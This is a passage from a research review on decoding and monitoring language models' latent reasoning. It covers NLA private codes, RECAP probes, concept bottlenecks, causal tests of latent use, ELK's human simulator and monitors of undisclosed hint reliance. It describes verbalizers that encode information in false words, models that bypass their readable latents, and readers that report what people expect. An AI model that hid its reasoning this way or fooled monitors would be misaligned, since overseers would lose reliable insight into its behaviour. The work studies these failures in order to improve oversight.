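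In a second test, paraphrasing the explanations preserved 89% of the score, while masking their content words left 4%. The score therefore depends heavily on the gist and very little on the particulars. New probes on the same states were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. Most of the particulars were probably never in the state in a form that a linear probe can read, so a better verbalizer probably couldn't report them.

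### Private codes

An NLA can also score well by using false words as signals. To study this, Dingeto trained small models on synthetic stories, where the truth is always known. Each story names a character, a place and an object, and only later mentions an activity and an ending. The NLA reads a hidden state taken between these two parts, so the state can't contain the activity or the ending.

One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The NLA's explanation, which began "A story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror", scored 0.94. Changing the correct name lowered the score by only 0.01, but changing the wrong words "market" and "mirror" lowered it by 0.10 and 0.11. The explanation also described Mia painting, an activity that the state couldn't have contained, and changing that word lowered the score by 0.14. The reconstructor was using these false words to recover something else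 about the state.

Dingeto calls such conventions *private codes*. They appeared in all five runs with standard training. In the affected parts of the explanations, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true ones.

Dingeto tests for a code by replacing the reconstructor with an independent one that has never seen the verbalizer's output. Grounding in the affected parts then fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't just worse than the old one. Rewording the explanations would be a weaker test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' explanations, shuffled the points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Those checks can catch a code that depends on wording, but they would miss Mia's market, because the French translation would still mention a market.

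Rewarding the verbalizer for better claims has had mixed results. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. It made the claims considerably more accurate when used only for a short final phase, but made the explanations vague when used throughout training. Such a judge also can't check claims about what the model is working out. In one of their tests, Qwen3-8B had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, so any intermediate reasoning stayed hidden. A second judge checked whether the explanation mentioned a plausible technique. Scores rose over the first 100 training iterations and later declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. Dingeto rewarded grounding directly, but the reward went up only because the verbalizer packaged its sentences differently, and the independent audit found no improvement.

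### Two repairs that fail

If the state doesn't contain the content, the model has to change. One obvious approach is to pull each state towards its own reconstruction, so that the text describes it better. Suppose, as a simplification, that an explanation preserves some directions of the state and loses the rest, so that $\hat h = Ph$ for a projection $P$. The added loss and its gradient are

$$\lVert h - Ph \rVert^2 = \lVert (I-P)h \rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_h = 2(I-P)h$$

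Each training step leaves $Ph$ unchanged and shrinks the rest of the state. If the explanation conveys "a problem about books" but not 1200, this loss removes 1200 from the state instead of teaching the verbalizer to mention it. Dingeto found this *collapse* at every strength tested, while the model's ability to predict text didn't change. Freshly trained probes could no longer recover the content either, so the model hadn't just moved it elsewhere in the state.

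Another approach is to fit a probe once, freeze it and use it while the model continues to train. Here the content survives but the probe goes stale. Within 1,500 further training steps, readers that had worked well were close to chance. The model still stored the same facts but in different directions. Dingeto could repair the readers without any labels by running the old and new versions of the model on the same texts and fitting a map between their states:

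$$h_{\mathrm{old}} \approx A\,h_{\mathrm{new}} + b$$

Applying the old reader to $A\,h_{\mathrm{new}} + b$ restored its performance in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the states had been stretched as well as rotated. Anyone who monitors a model during training would need to repeat this correction regularly, and the correction only restores access to information the model already stores.

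### RECAP's objective

Dingeto's own method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), trains linear probes and the model at the same time. During training these probes are called heads. The objective is the general readability loss with the simplest possible reader:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta),\, y\big)$$

The task loss is now the ordinary loss for predicting text, and the weight $w$ takes the place of $\lambda$. The targets $y$ are facts that anyone can establish without looking inside the model. In the experiments on real text, they include whether each of $K$ chosen words occurs in the recent text. For one such word, with $y = 1$ if it occurs and 0 if not, the head computes $p = \sigma(v \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its loss and the gradient that reaches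 the state are

$$\ell = -\omega\, y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p), \qquad \nabla_h \ell = \big[-\omega\, y\,(1-p) + (1-y)\,p\big]\, v$$

Here $\omega$ gives extra weight to cases where the word occurs. Training moves the state along $v$ when the word occurs and against $v$ when it doesn't. The direction $v$ is trained along with the model, so it can't become outdated the way a frozen probe does.

The external target prevents collapse. It comes from the text, so a state that loses the word makes the head's prediction worse and raises the loss. If the target were the state's own reconstruction, deleting content would bring the two closer together and lower the loss.

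Each head reads the state directly, so there is also no text in which a private code could form. But the score of any reader trained with the model can be misleading, so Dingeto discards the heads and measures readability only with new probes. These are fitted to the finished model on one set of texts and tested on another.

None of these experiments involve latent reasoning. The states come from models reading text, and the text has already stated the designated content. To apply RECAP to John's problem, a designer would need to set 1200 as the target at a chosen latent, which again requires a reference trace.

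### Results and cost

On the synthetic stories, new probes recovered the designated content every time in all five RECAP runs, and the prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). The heads recovered nothing about the activity and ending, which the state can't contain. New NLAs trained on these models described Mia's forest and compass correctly, and the private codes disappeared.

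However, the NLAs still made false claims about some kinds of detail. In one test, none of their 1,200 claims about names, places and objects was false, compared with 733 of 1,200 for an ordinary model. But 706 of their 800 claims about activities and endings were false. The NLAs had learned to produce full story summaries, so they made up whatever they couldn't get from the state.

Dingeto then trained Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters, on a further 500 million tokens of ordinary text. The heads read the state after the sixth layer and had to predict which of the $K$ words had occurred recently and identify a word eight tokens back. The table gives the rise in prediction loss and the AUC of new probes. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random passage containing the word above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

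| Designated words | Head loss | Weight $w$ | Rise in prediction loss (nats) | New probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | plain | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.000 |
| 64 | plain | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

A rise of 0.010 nats increases perplexity by about 1%. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval is −0.015 to 0.034 nats, so the true increase with 64 words could be zero or several times the estimate. With 512 words, perplexity rises by 15–22%. Packing 512 facts into a state of 768 numbers probably explains part of this, but the weight on the heads was also ten times as high as in the 64-word run with the smallest increase. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the rise comes from the number of words alone.

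The balanced loss gives rare words more weight, to prevent a shortcut. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of passages. With the plain loss ($\omega = 1$), a head that ignores the state and always answers "1% likely" has an average loss of

$$-0.01 \log 0.01 - 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.056$$

Guessing 50% every time would give a loss of 0.693, so a head that always answers 1% appears to have learned a great deal even though it has decoded nothing. This happened with 512 words, where the plain loss fell as far as it could but new probes could not decode any of the words. With $\omega = 100$, always answering 1% gives a loss of about 4.6, and even the best constant answer gives about 1.4. The head can then get a lower loss only by telling the passages apart, and the AUC rises to 0.97–0.99.

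Targets that rule out this shortcut by design also work at much lower weights. One such target is the word eight tokens back, which the probe must pick from 64 candidates. At a weight of 0.03, new probes still identified it 95% of the time, with no measurable harm to the model. Under the plain loss, the test for whether a word was present failed even at a weight of 0.3.

RECAP made only the designated words easier to decode, and other words stayed as hard to decode as in the ordinary model. An overseer would therefore have to know in advance which facts will matter. The heads also have to stay in place during fine-tuning, or the effect soon erodes. Nothing in the objective makes the model use the information it stores.

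### What the verbalizer leaves out

RECAP helps a new NLA on Pythia-160M, but much less than it helps a probe. With RECAP, the NLA named recent words correctly 44% of the time, compared with 6% on the ordinary model, and it found 29% of the words that were there, compared with 7%. But 78% of the words it named were grounded, far more than were correct, so private codes probably remain.

Dingeto traced the shortfall to the verbalizer's text generation. When a new probe reported as many of the designated words as the verbalizer did, about 80% of its reports were correct, compared with 44–63% of the verbalizer's. Dingeto then rebuilt the text generator to receive a richer form of the state. The information reached the generator, since the designated words could be decoded from its hidden state just before it began writing, with a score of about 0.80. Yet only 56–63% of the words it wrote were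 correct. A larger language model, a direct reward for truth and explicit training on absent words all failed to close the gap. For designated facts, the linear probe is therefore more reliable than the free text, which can at most suggest what to check.

### Older ways to constrain a hidden state

RECAP derives from *deep supervision*, a technique from around 2015 that attaches extra output heads to a network's hidden layers and trains them to predict the same label as the final output. This pushes early layers towards the answer, much as a loss on every loop pushes a looped model's early states towards the next word. RECAP keeps the extra heads but trains them to predict other facts.

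Two other earlier methods restrict the state itself. *Codebook features* replace it with entries from a fixed list, like the codes in Discrete Latent Reasoning, but without labels for what each entry should mean. A *concept bottleneck* passes information only through variables with human-readable names. The network predicts the concepts $c = g(x)$ from the input, then computes the answer $y = f(c)$ from the concepts alone. For John's problem, the concepts might be "total pages: 1200" and "pages per day: 20", and the answer could depend only on these. RECAP can't guarantee this because it doesn't constrain the rest of the state.

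A strict bottleneck loses any information that isn't on its list of concepts. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason, and some designs add a second channel without named concepts. Even a strict bottleneck can still leak other information through the concept values. If a concept's strength can be any number from 0 to 1, the difference between 0.71 and 0.72 can carry information unrelated to the concept's name.

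### A concept bottleneck with 8 billion parameters

In the largest recent test of this idea, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). This diffusion language model fills in masked words in blocks instead of always predicting the next one. An automatic labelling system supplied more than 33,000 concepts, covering things like subject matter and tone, and marked which ones occur in each short stretch of the training text.

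Between the last layer and the output layer, a concept module splits the hidden state into three parts:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$$

Each named concept has a vector $K_i$ and a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The vectors $U_j$ belong to roughly 100,000 further concepts that the model learns without names, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Since the output layer is linear, the score of any word $y$ splits exactly in the same way, with $W_y$ for that word's row of the output matrix:

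$$\bar h \cdot W_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

But this isn't a strict bottleneck, because substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ gives $\bar h = h$, so the output layer receives the same state it would have received without the module. The restriction comes only from training. One loss rewards the model for predicting the labelled concepts, much as RECAP's heads do with designated words. Training also drops $\varepsilon$ at random, which discourages the model from relying on it. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues at first often replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones. They phased this out before training ended, because no labels are available in use.

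The module accounts for 4% of the parameters. The main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, and the model's average benchmark score came within roughly 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ in data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance. A smaller experiment provides more direct evidence that a strict bottleneck would substantially reduce capability. Madsen and colleagues removed $\varepsilon$ from models with about a billion parameters, but put it back because the models lost too much capability.

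Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score. That figure combines the named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could read. The named concepts are also mostly too broad for a reader to follow a calculation with them. On John's problem they might identify arithmetic or books, but none would represent 1200. Because the module comes after the last layer, the model can also compute 1200 in its middle layers and use it there without passing it through a concept.

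## Does the model use the reasoning that is decoded?

A readability loss rewards latents that a reader can decode, whether or not the model uses them. Since the model can often get the answer from the question alone, an overseer who reads "3\*400=1200" from a latent may learn something true about the latent without learning how the model got its answer.

### Reliance and content

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, split the problem into two conditions. (This is a different group from the one behind SIM-CoT.) Their condition of *latent reliance* requires the answer to change if someone takes the latents away and leaves the question in place. Their condition of *reasoning capability* requires the text $\hat c(z)$, which a fixed decoder recovers from the latents alone, to be one of the valid derivations $\mathcal{T}(x,a)$ that lead from the question $x$ to the answer $a$:

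$$p(\cdot \mid x, z_{1:K}) \neq p(\cdot \mid x, \varnothing), \qquad \hat c(z_{1:K}) \in \mathcal{T}(x, a)$$

Ordinary training doesn't tie the decoded reasoning to the answer. Its answer term, $-\log p(a \mid x, z_{1:K})$, conditions on the question $x$ as well as the latents. If the answering part ignores the latents, $p(a \mid x, z_{1:K})$ is the same for every $z_{1:K}$. The answer term then depends only on how well the model solves the problem from the question, and the readability term depends only on the latents, so training can lower both without connecting them. The loss therefore permits the model to bypass its latents, but this won't necessarily happen. If a problem is too hard to solve directly, a model that ignores its latents will have a higher answer term.

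The two conditions are also not enough to show that the model uses the decoded reasoning. A model might need some vector in each latent slot to answer at all, and its latents might decode to a valid derivation, yet its answer might be the same whichever derivation they held. Swapping in another problem's latents, as with the four-book version of John's problem, would show whether the answer depends on the derivation.

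### Swapping, deleting and randomizing latents

Wei, Jiang and colleagues ran these tests on 300 arithmetic problems with two earlier systems and their own method, CALR. Render-of-Thought (RoT) trains continuous latents to match features of pictures of the written solution. The other earlier system is Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), whose codes also come from pictures of text. The table gives accuracy when the answering model receives different inputs:

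| Input to the answering model | RoT | DLR | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and its own latents | 43.0% | 53.0% | 64.3% |
| Question and another problem's latents | 42.0% | 53.0% | 1.4% |
| Question and one fixed set of latents | 43.0% | 53.0% | 1.1% |
| Question and random vectors | 1.0% | 52.0% | 1.7% |
| Question only | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Its own latents only | 2.0% | 1.0% | 61.9% |

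RoT doesn't work without its latents, but it still works when they are replaced with latents from any other problem. It therefore meets the reliance condition, even though the latents give the answering model no information about the problem. They may still help by adding positions at which the model can compute, since the layers above each latent can attend to the question. The decoder recovered only 1% of the arithmetic steps from RoT's latents.

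DLR has the opposite problem, because its latents carry reasoning that the model barely uses. Wei, Jiang and colleagues found that the decoder recovered 53% of the steps of the right problem from the latents, compared with 13% when they scored the same text against another problem. DLR's decoded examples had left open whether the model uses the decoded reasoning. These results settle that question at least for the version trained without reinforcement learning, which Wei, Jiang and colleagues reproduced themselves. They did not test the version whose reward depends on the decoded text.

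DLR's score without latents is surprisingly high, given that Qwen3-VL-4B, the main model in these experiments, reaches only 26.2% on the full test set after training on questions and answers alone. Learning to produce the codes may have taught DLR to solve more of the problem while processing the question. If so, the codes helped during training but do little afterwards.

Attention and gradients would have been poor guides to whether the models use their latents. The answer's gradient with respect to the latents, divided by its gradient with respect to the question, was largest for RoT (1.12, against 0.26 for CALR and 0.13 for DLR). A large gradient means that some small change to the latents would alter the answer, but the differences between one problem's latents and another's may not affect it.

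Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, found the same gap in Coconut-style models but drew a more favourable conclusion. Removing all the latents changed 10.7% of answers, and transplanting latents from one problem into another changed 2.5%, whereas transplanting written reasoning changed 95%. Small edits to an early latent, each in a direction chosen to make a particular answer more likely, changed up to 24.1%. They take these edits, along with the close geometric match between latents and written steps, as evidence that the latents faithfully encode the reasoning. But edits chosen this way show that the latents can steer the model, and the transplants are a better test of whether the latents' ordinary content does.

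The bypass also appears in models that reason about images. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced the latents of four such systems with uninformative vectors, and accuracy on two benchmarks barely changed. Ideal latents, computed from the correct intermediate images, gave only marginal gains. The models made little use of even good latents, so poor latents weren't the main obstacle.

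RECAP doesn't provide better evidence that the model uses the decoded reasoning. When Dingeto patched the hidden state that RECAP had made readable, the model's behaviour changed by only about 0.003. The designated facts were mostly words from the recent text, which the model could access directly, so it had little need for the copy in the hidden state.

### Hiding the question from the reader

CALR's remedy is to train the latents through a reader that never sees the question. Training has two stages. In the first, an image encoder turns a picture of the written solution into 256 vectors, and a small network condenses these into 32 reference latents from which a frozen decoder can write the solution out again. A reader then learns to give both the answer and the derivation from the 32 latents alone. In the second stage, the reader is frozen too, and the model learns to produce latents from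 the question $x$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\rho(a \mid z) - \eta \log p_\rho(c \mid z) - \lambda \log p_D(c \mid z), \qquad z = G_\theta(x)$$

where $c$ is the reference trace, $\rho$ the reader, $D$ the decoder and $G_\theta$ the model that produces the latents. The question enters only through $z$. A reader that ignored $z$ would give the same answer to every question, so the answer term now rewards the model for putting problem-specific information into its latents.

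In the best version, the same model produces the latents and answers from them, and it has access to the question when in use. During training, a placeholder often replaces the question in the answering part's input, so that this part has to learn to rely on the latents. The model produces them in four blocks of eight latents, each depending on the earlier blocks.

On Qwen3-VL-4B, CALR scored 63.8% on GSM8K, compared with 37.8% for RoT with the same 32 latents and 81.2% for written reasoning. Hiding the question accounts for only part of the gain. When the model produced all 32 latents at once, accuracy was 39.7% without the external reader or the placeholder, 46.8% with only the reader, and 52.2% with both. Producing the latents in blocks added the remaining 11.6 points.

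The swap results in the table don't prove that the model uses the decoded reasoning, because a model that stores only the answer in its latents could produce the same results. Nothing in the answer term prevents the model from computing 60 while it processes the question about John's books and storing only "60" in the latents. Another problem's latents would then give the wrong answer, and the right latents would give the correct answer without the question, as CALR's do. The decoder did recover 74% of the arithmetic steps from CALR's latents, and only 7% when scored against another problem, so the latents contain more than the answer, but this doesn't show that the model uses those steps to produce its answer.

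Wei, Jiang and colleagues therefore ran a more careful test, which John's problem can illustrate. The first result is 1200, and dividing by 20 gives 60. A second problem, such as 1800 pages at 30 pages a day, has a different first result but the same answer. While the model works on John's problem, the researchers would replace the second block of latents that it feeds back to itself with the second block from the other problem, then let it produce the third and fourth blocks again. If the later blocks build on the first result, the answer should become 1800/20 = 90, which is the answer to neither problem. A model that only copied a stored answer would still give 60.

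On two sets of 120 problems, the model gave the equivalent of 90 in 75% and 80% of cases. When only the reader received the replacement block and the later blocks stayed unchanged, the model did so in 0.8% of cases. When the replacement block came from a problem with the same first result but a different answer, the model kept its original answer in 87.5% and 82.5% of cases, as often as when the block was replaced with itself. This is the best evidence so far that a model trained with a readability loss uses the decoded content in its reasoning, though it covers only one model on grade-school arithmetic.

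Even CALR doesn't rely only on its latents to reach the answer. When the researchers replaced earlier blocks with blocks from another problem during generation, but kept the originals for the part that produces the answer, accuracy fell from 63.8% to 45.4%. The model can often recover because it still has access to the question as it produces each block.

*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) uses an architecture that prevents the model from bypassing its latent reasoning. The method lets the latent state reread the image as often as needed, then removes every other source of information about the image before the model answers, so any image information used in the answer must come from the final latent.

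### Readable reasoning without a readability loss

Coconut and CODI were trained with no readability loss, so they provide a baseline both for how well reasoning can be decoded and for whether the model uses it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found complete reference traces in up to 65–93% of correct answers and in 24–36% of wrong ones. To check that the search wasn't finding traces by chance, they also searched for the traces of five unrelated problems, and found at least one only 2–8% of the time.

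They then looked for traces without knowing the reference solution. Their method takes the top-ranked whole number at each latent and lists the calculations that could have produced it from earlier numbers. It checks each candidate by editing the question. If a latent for John's problem decodes to 1200 and the candidate is 3 × 400, changing the three books to four should turn the 1200 into 1600. When GPT-2 with Coconut answered correctly, the method found a verified trace for 93% of problems if each step had to pass at least one of three such edits, and for 67% if each step had to pass all three. It found verified traces much less often for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points.

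These edits show that the latents depend on the question, but not that the answer depends on the latents, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe are clear that their evidence is correlational. In a separate test, they cut the latent reasoning short. On arithmetic, every model needed at least some of its latents to reach its usual answer. On the logic puzzles, the models needed almost none of their latents, while models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47–98% of it.

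Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, through latents or through written steps, so all three modes shared the same training data. On those puzzles, accuracy with direct answers and with latents differed by at most 0.4 points. The advantage reported for latent reasoning therefore seems to come from training on worked solutions. Even on arithmetic, using latents raised accuracy over direct answers by at most 5.9 points, and it slightly lowered accuracy in two of the four models.

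Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared Coconut and CODI with control models that lacked the latent recurrence or the training curriculum. Arithmetic could be decoded from the controls too. Finding a number such as 1200 in a latent is therefore not evidence that latent reasoning produced it, since a similar model without latent reasoning may hold the same number in the same place. When they intervened on the latents, some affected the models' behaviour much more than others.

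Whether the answer depends on a decoded value also varies with the latent's position. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a task in which the model updates a value three times. They took pairs of problems with the same last input but different values after the second update, and copied the model's internal state at one position from one problem to the other. This changed the answer to that of the problem the state came from in 80.1% of cases at the first latent, 71.5% at the second, and 0.5% at the fifth. A reader applied to the late latents might still find the second value, even though the answer no longer depends on it there.

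### Use of latents during training

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tracked when models stop using their reasoning. They worked mainly with ProsQA, a set of puzzles in which the model reads statements such as "every lorpus is a zumpus" and chooses which of two categories something belongs to. They changed one statement in each of 405 puzzles so that the other category became correct, then measured *counterfactual responsiveness*, the share of originally correct answers that switched to the new correct answer.

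As Coconut replaced the second and third written steps with latents, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Someone tracking only accuracy would have thought the model was getting better at reasoning. At the checkpoints with the best validation scores, responsiveness was 72.5% for written reasoning, 16.6% for Coconut, 3.8% for CODI and 0.3% for a model trained only on answers. CODI was unresponsive from the start. In a late Coconut checkpoint, accuracy was 96.8% after edits that left the answer unchanged and 20.9% after edits that changed it, so the edits didn't simply confuse the models.

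Replacing the latents with noise also had less effect as training went on. But when Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on GSM8K, the trend depended on the form of the answer. The latents lost influence during training, as on ProsQA, when the model chose between two options, but gained influence when it gave an open-ended numerical answer. This fits Dilgren and Wiegreffe's contrast between puzzles and arithmetic, though there was only one training run for each version.

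The loss of responsiveness comes from removing written steps. When Jin and colleagues extended one stage of the curriculum by six epochs, responsiveness held steady, then fell as soon as they removed the next written step. They then restored a target by adding a simple readability loss, which trained each new latent to predict, through the model's output layer, the first token of the category that the replaced step had reached. This raised final responsiveness from 10% to 30%, and accuracy improved slightly.

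That result is encouraging because it suggests that a readability loss can change how a model reaches its answers, not just what can be decoded from its latents. But it comes from GPT-2 on one task, and 30% is still far below the figure for written reasoning. Responsiveness also measures the reaction to a change in the question, so the improvement doesn't prove that the answer passes through the latents.

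### When the decoder does the work

Even if the model does use its latents, the decoder may have multiplied the 3 and the 400 itself. Information theory can't separate this case from one in which the latent holds the product. Either way, the latent determines the product, so

$$H(\text{"1200"} \mid z_1) = 0$$

and the argument that Chen and colleagues gave for decoder losses applies equally to both.

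One way to keep the reader from solving the task itself is to use one too weak to do so. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the usual argument that linear probes are simple enough to read what a state encodes instead of learning the task. Its probes are unusual because they predict whether copying a state from a written solution into a run without written reasoning would produce the right answer, so their labels come from interventions.

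Even a linear probe can do more arithmetic than one might think. Suppose that a latent stores the logarithms of John's two numbers. A probe that adds them and compares the sum with a threshold computes

$$\log 3 + \log 400 > \log 1000$$

and correctly reports that the total exceeds 1,000 pages, although the model has not multiplied anything. Weakness has a cost in the other direction too, since a weak reader will miss content stored in a more complicated form.

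The logit lens is more reassuring than a trained decoder because it has no weights of its own that could learn the task. In three of the four models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied, the latents mostly held results without the numbers used to calculate them. They found complete traces in 65–71% of correct answers when the search could take operands from the question, but in only 8–17% when it could not. If a problem requires 3 × 400, and 1200 appears among the top tokens but neither 3 nor 400 does, the model very probably did the multiplication itself.

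CALR and SELR hide the question from the reader, which prevents a cruder version of the error, where the reader solves the whole problem itself. Dingeto's control serves a similar purpose by asking the reader for facts that the latent state can't contain. With either method, the reader can still finish a calculation if the latent state contains the inputs.

CALR's substitution test can't distinguish a replaced block that held 1800 from one that held two numbers that multiply to 1800. This matters less if the overseer only wants to know what the model was acting on. In both cases the later blocks behave as if the first result were 1800, so a reader that reported 1800 would give the overseer that information.

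### The human simulator

A more worrying possibility is that the reader learns to report what people expect. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted video looks good. In some plans a thief tampers with the camera, so the video shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that video correctly, the system has to represent the tampering in its internal state. Its designers therefore train a *reporter*, which reads that state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

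People can train the reporter only on cases where they already know the answer, and two different reporters do equally well on these. The *direct translator* converts the system's internal representation of events into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data doesn't include those cases. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

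Decoders trained on reference traces have a similar problem. Let $m$ be the steps the model actually took and $c$ the steps in the reference trace, which is always the training target. A decoder that reports the model's steps gets the same loss as one that writes a standard solution when $m = c$, and a higher loss when $m \neq c$. A readability loss can make the problem worse than in the vault, because it also trains the model. The model may learn to store a standard solution in its latents, where the decoder can read it, while computing the answer some other way.

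Hiding the question doesn't fix this, because a latent that carries the numbers from John's problem gives the decoder enough to write the textbook solution. CALR's second condition wouldn't catch a human simulator either. It requires the decoded text to be a valid derivation, and a human simulator would produce valid derivations very reliably.

The two kinds of reader should give different results when the model answers wrongly. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the reference trace in problems that the model got wrong, the latents encoded an incorrect trace more strongly. A decoder trained on reference traces could pick out the weaker, correct trace, and an overseer would then see sound reasoning alongside a wrong answer. SELR's account of Tom's sailing trip, which has correct steps and a wrong answer, is consistent with this, but one example can't establish the cause.

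Preferring simple reporters helps only if translating the system's internal state is simpler than simulating a human's answers, and it may not be. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to that state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers would then depend on the state without describing it. If the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this variant is too, so a preference for simplicity would select it.

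Tests that use causal edits are harder to pass in this way. If changing a latent turns the decoded 1200 into 1800 and also moves the answer from 60 to 90, the reader has reported something the model uses, regardless of what the reader learned from people. However, the test requires knowing in advance that the new answer should be 90. This can be calculated for arithmetic, but no formula predicts how the behaviour should change when a decoded sentence about a plan or a motive changes.

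## Do readable latent states make misbehaviour easier to detect?

A warning that something is wrong may be enough to prompt an overseer to look closer, even without a true account of the model's reasoning. A *monitor* that gives such warnings only has to score bad cases higher than good ones, which researchers can test directly if they know which cases are bad. Ferreira and colleagues did so for CODI, SIM-CoT and written reasoning, all based on Llama 3.2 1B.

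### A hint that gives away the answer

The misbehaviour in the study is relying on a hint. Each problem includes an added sentence in which the user guesses the answer and asks what the model thinks. If the user guesses 60 for the problem about John's books, the model relies on the hint if it takes the 60 from the user instead of calculating it. The test stands in for cases where a leaked answer or a user's stated belief influences a model without being mentioned in its reasoning.

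The answer alone can't reveal this, because the model may have calculated 60 by itself. Ferreira and colleagues therefore run every problem twice, with and without the hint. With $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_0$ for the two answers, the label is

$$Y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat y_1 = y_{\mathrm{hint}} \text{ and } \hat y_1 \neq \hat y_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the model answers 40 without the hint and 60 with it, $Y$ is 1. The monitor receives only the run with the hint and has to predict $Y$.

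The hint is always correct, because wrong hints would make reliance too easy to detect. On GSM8K, the latent models almost never reach a random wrong number by themselves, so an answer that matched a wrong hint would reveal that the model had relied on it. But once a model follows nearly every correct hint, $Y$ is 1 for almost exactly the problems it would otherwise get wrong. A monitor can then score well by judging how hard a problem is for the model, without detecting any copying.

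The released CODI and SIM-CoT models didn't exploit hints on arithmetic problems, and correct hints made them less accurate. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every model on a mixture of problems with and without hints, until it answered more than 90% of the hinted ones correctly. They saved several versions during each of three training runs to test the monitors on both rare and frequent reliance on hints. The results are averages over these versions.

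### What each monitor reads

The main text monitor is a language model fine-tuned to predict $Y$. It always receives the hinted question and whatever the model wrote, which for a latent model is only the answer. Some versions also receive decoded latents, either as the top ten logit-lens tokens for each latent or as the steps written by SIM-CoT's decoder. A second text monitor, Qwen3-14B, judges written reasoning without special training. The activation probe uses the model's hidden states at the answer tokens, from six layers, instead of text, and learns how much weight to give each position and layer.

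Ferreira and colleagues trained the monitors on arithmetic and on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions with written explanations. They then tested them on new problems of the same kind (GSM8K and ECQA) and on two unfamiliar datasets: SVAMP, which also has arithmetic word problems, and SIQA, which asks about social situations. The scores are AUROC, the same measure as the AUC of Dingeto's probes, where 0.5 is chance. (The GSM8K and ECQA figures are calculated from the reported changes between datasets, and rounding may put them off by 0.01.)

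| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Hidden states at the answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Answer and logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Hidden states at the answer | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
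| SIM-CoT | Answer and logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer and decoder text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Hidden states at the answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Written reasoning | Steps and answer (Qwen3-14B) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written reasoning | Steps and answer (fine-tuned) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Hidden states at the answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

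A simple rule that flags every answer matching the hint scored between 0.56 and 0.74. A monitor given only the question and the answer from the model that doesn't reason at all still reached 0.87 on GSM8K, which suggests that much of the success on arithmetic comes from judging difficulty.

### Why decoding helped with arithmetic only

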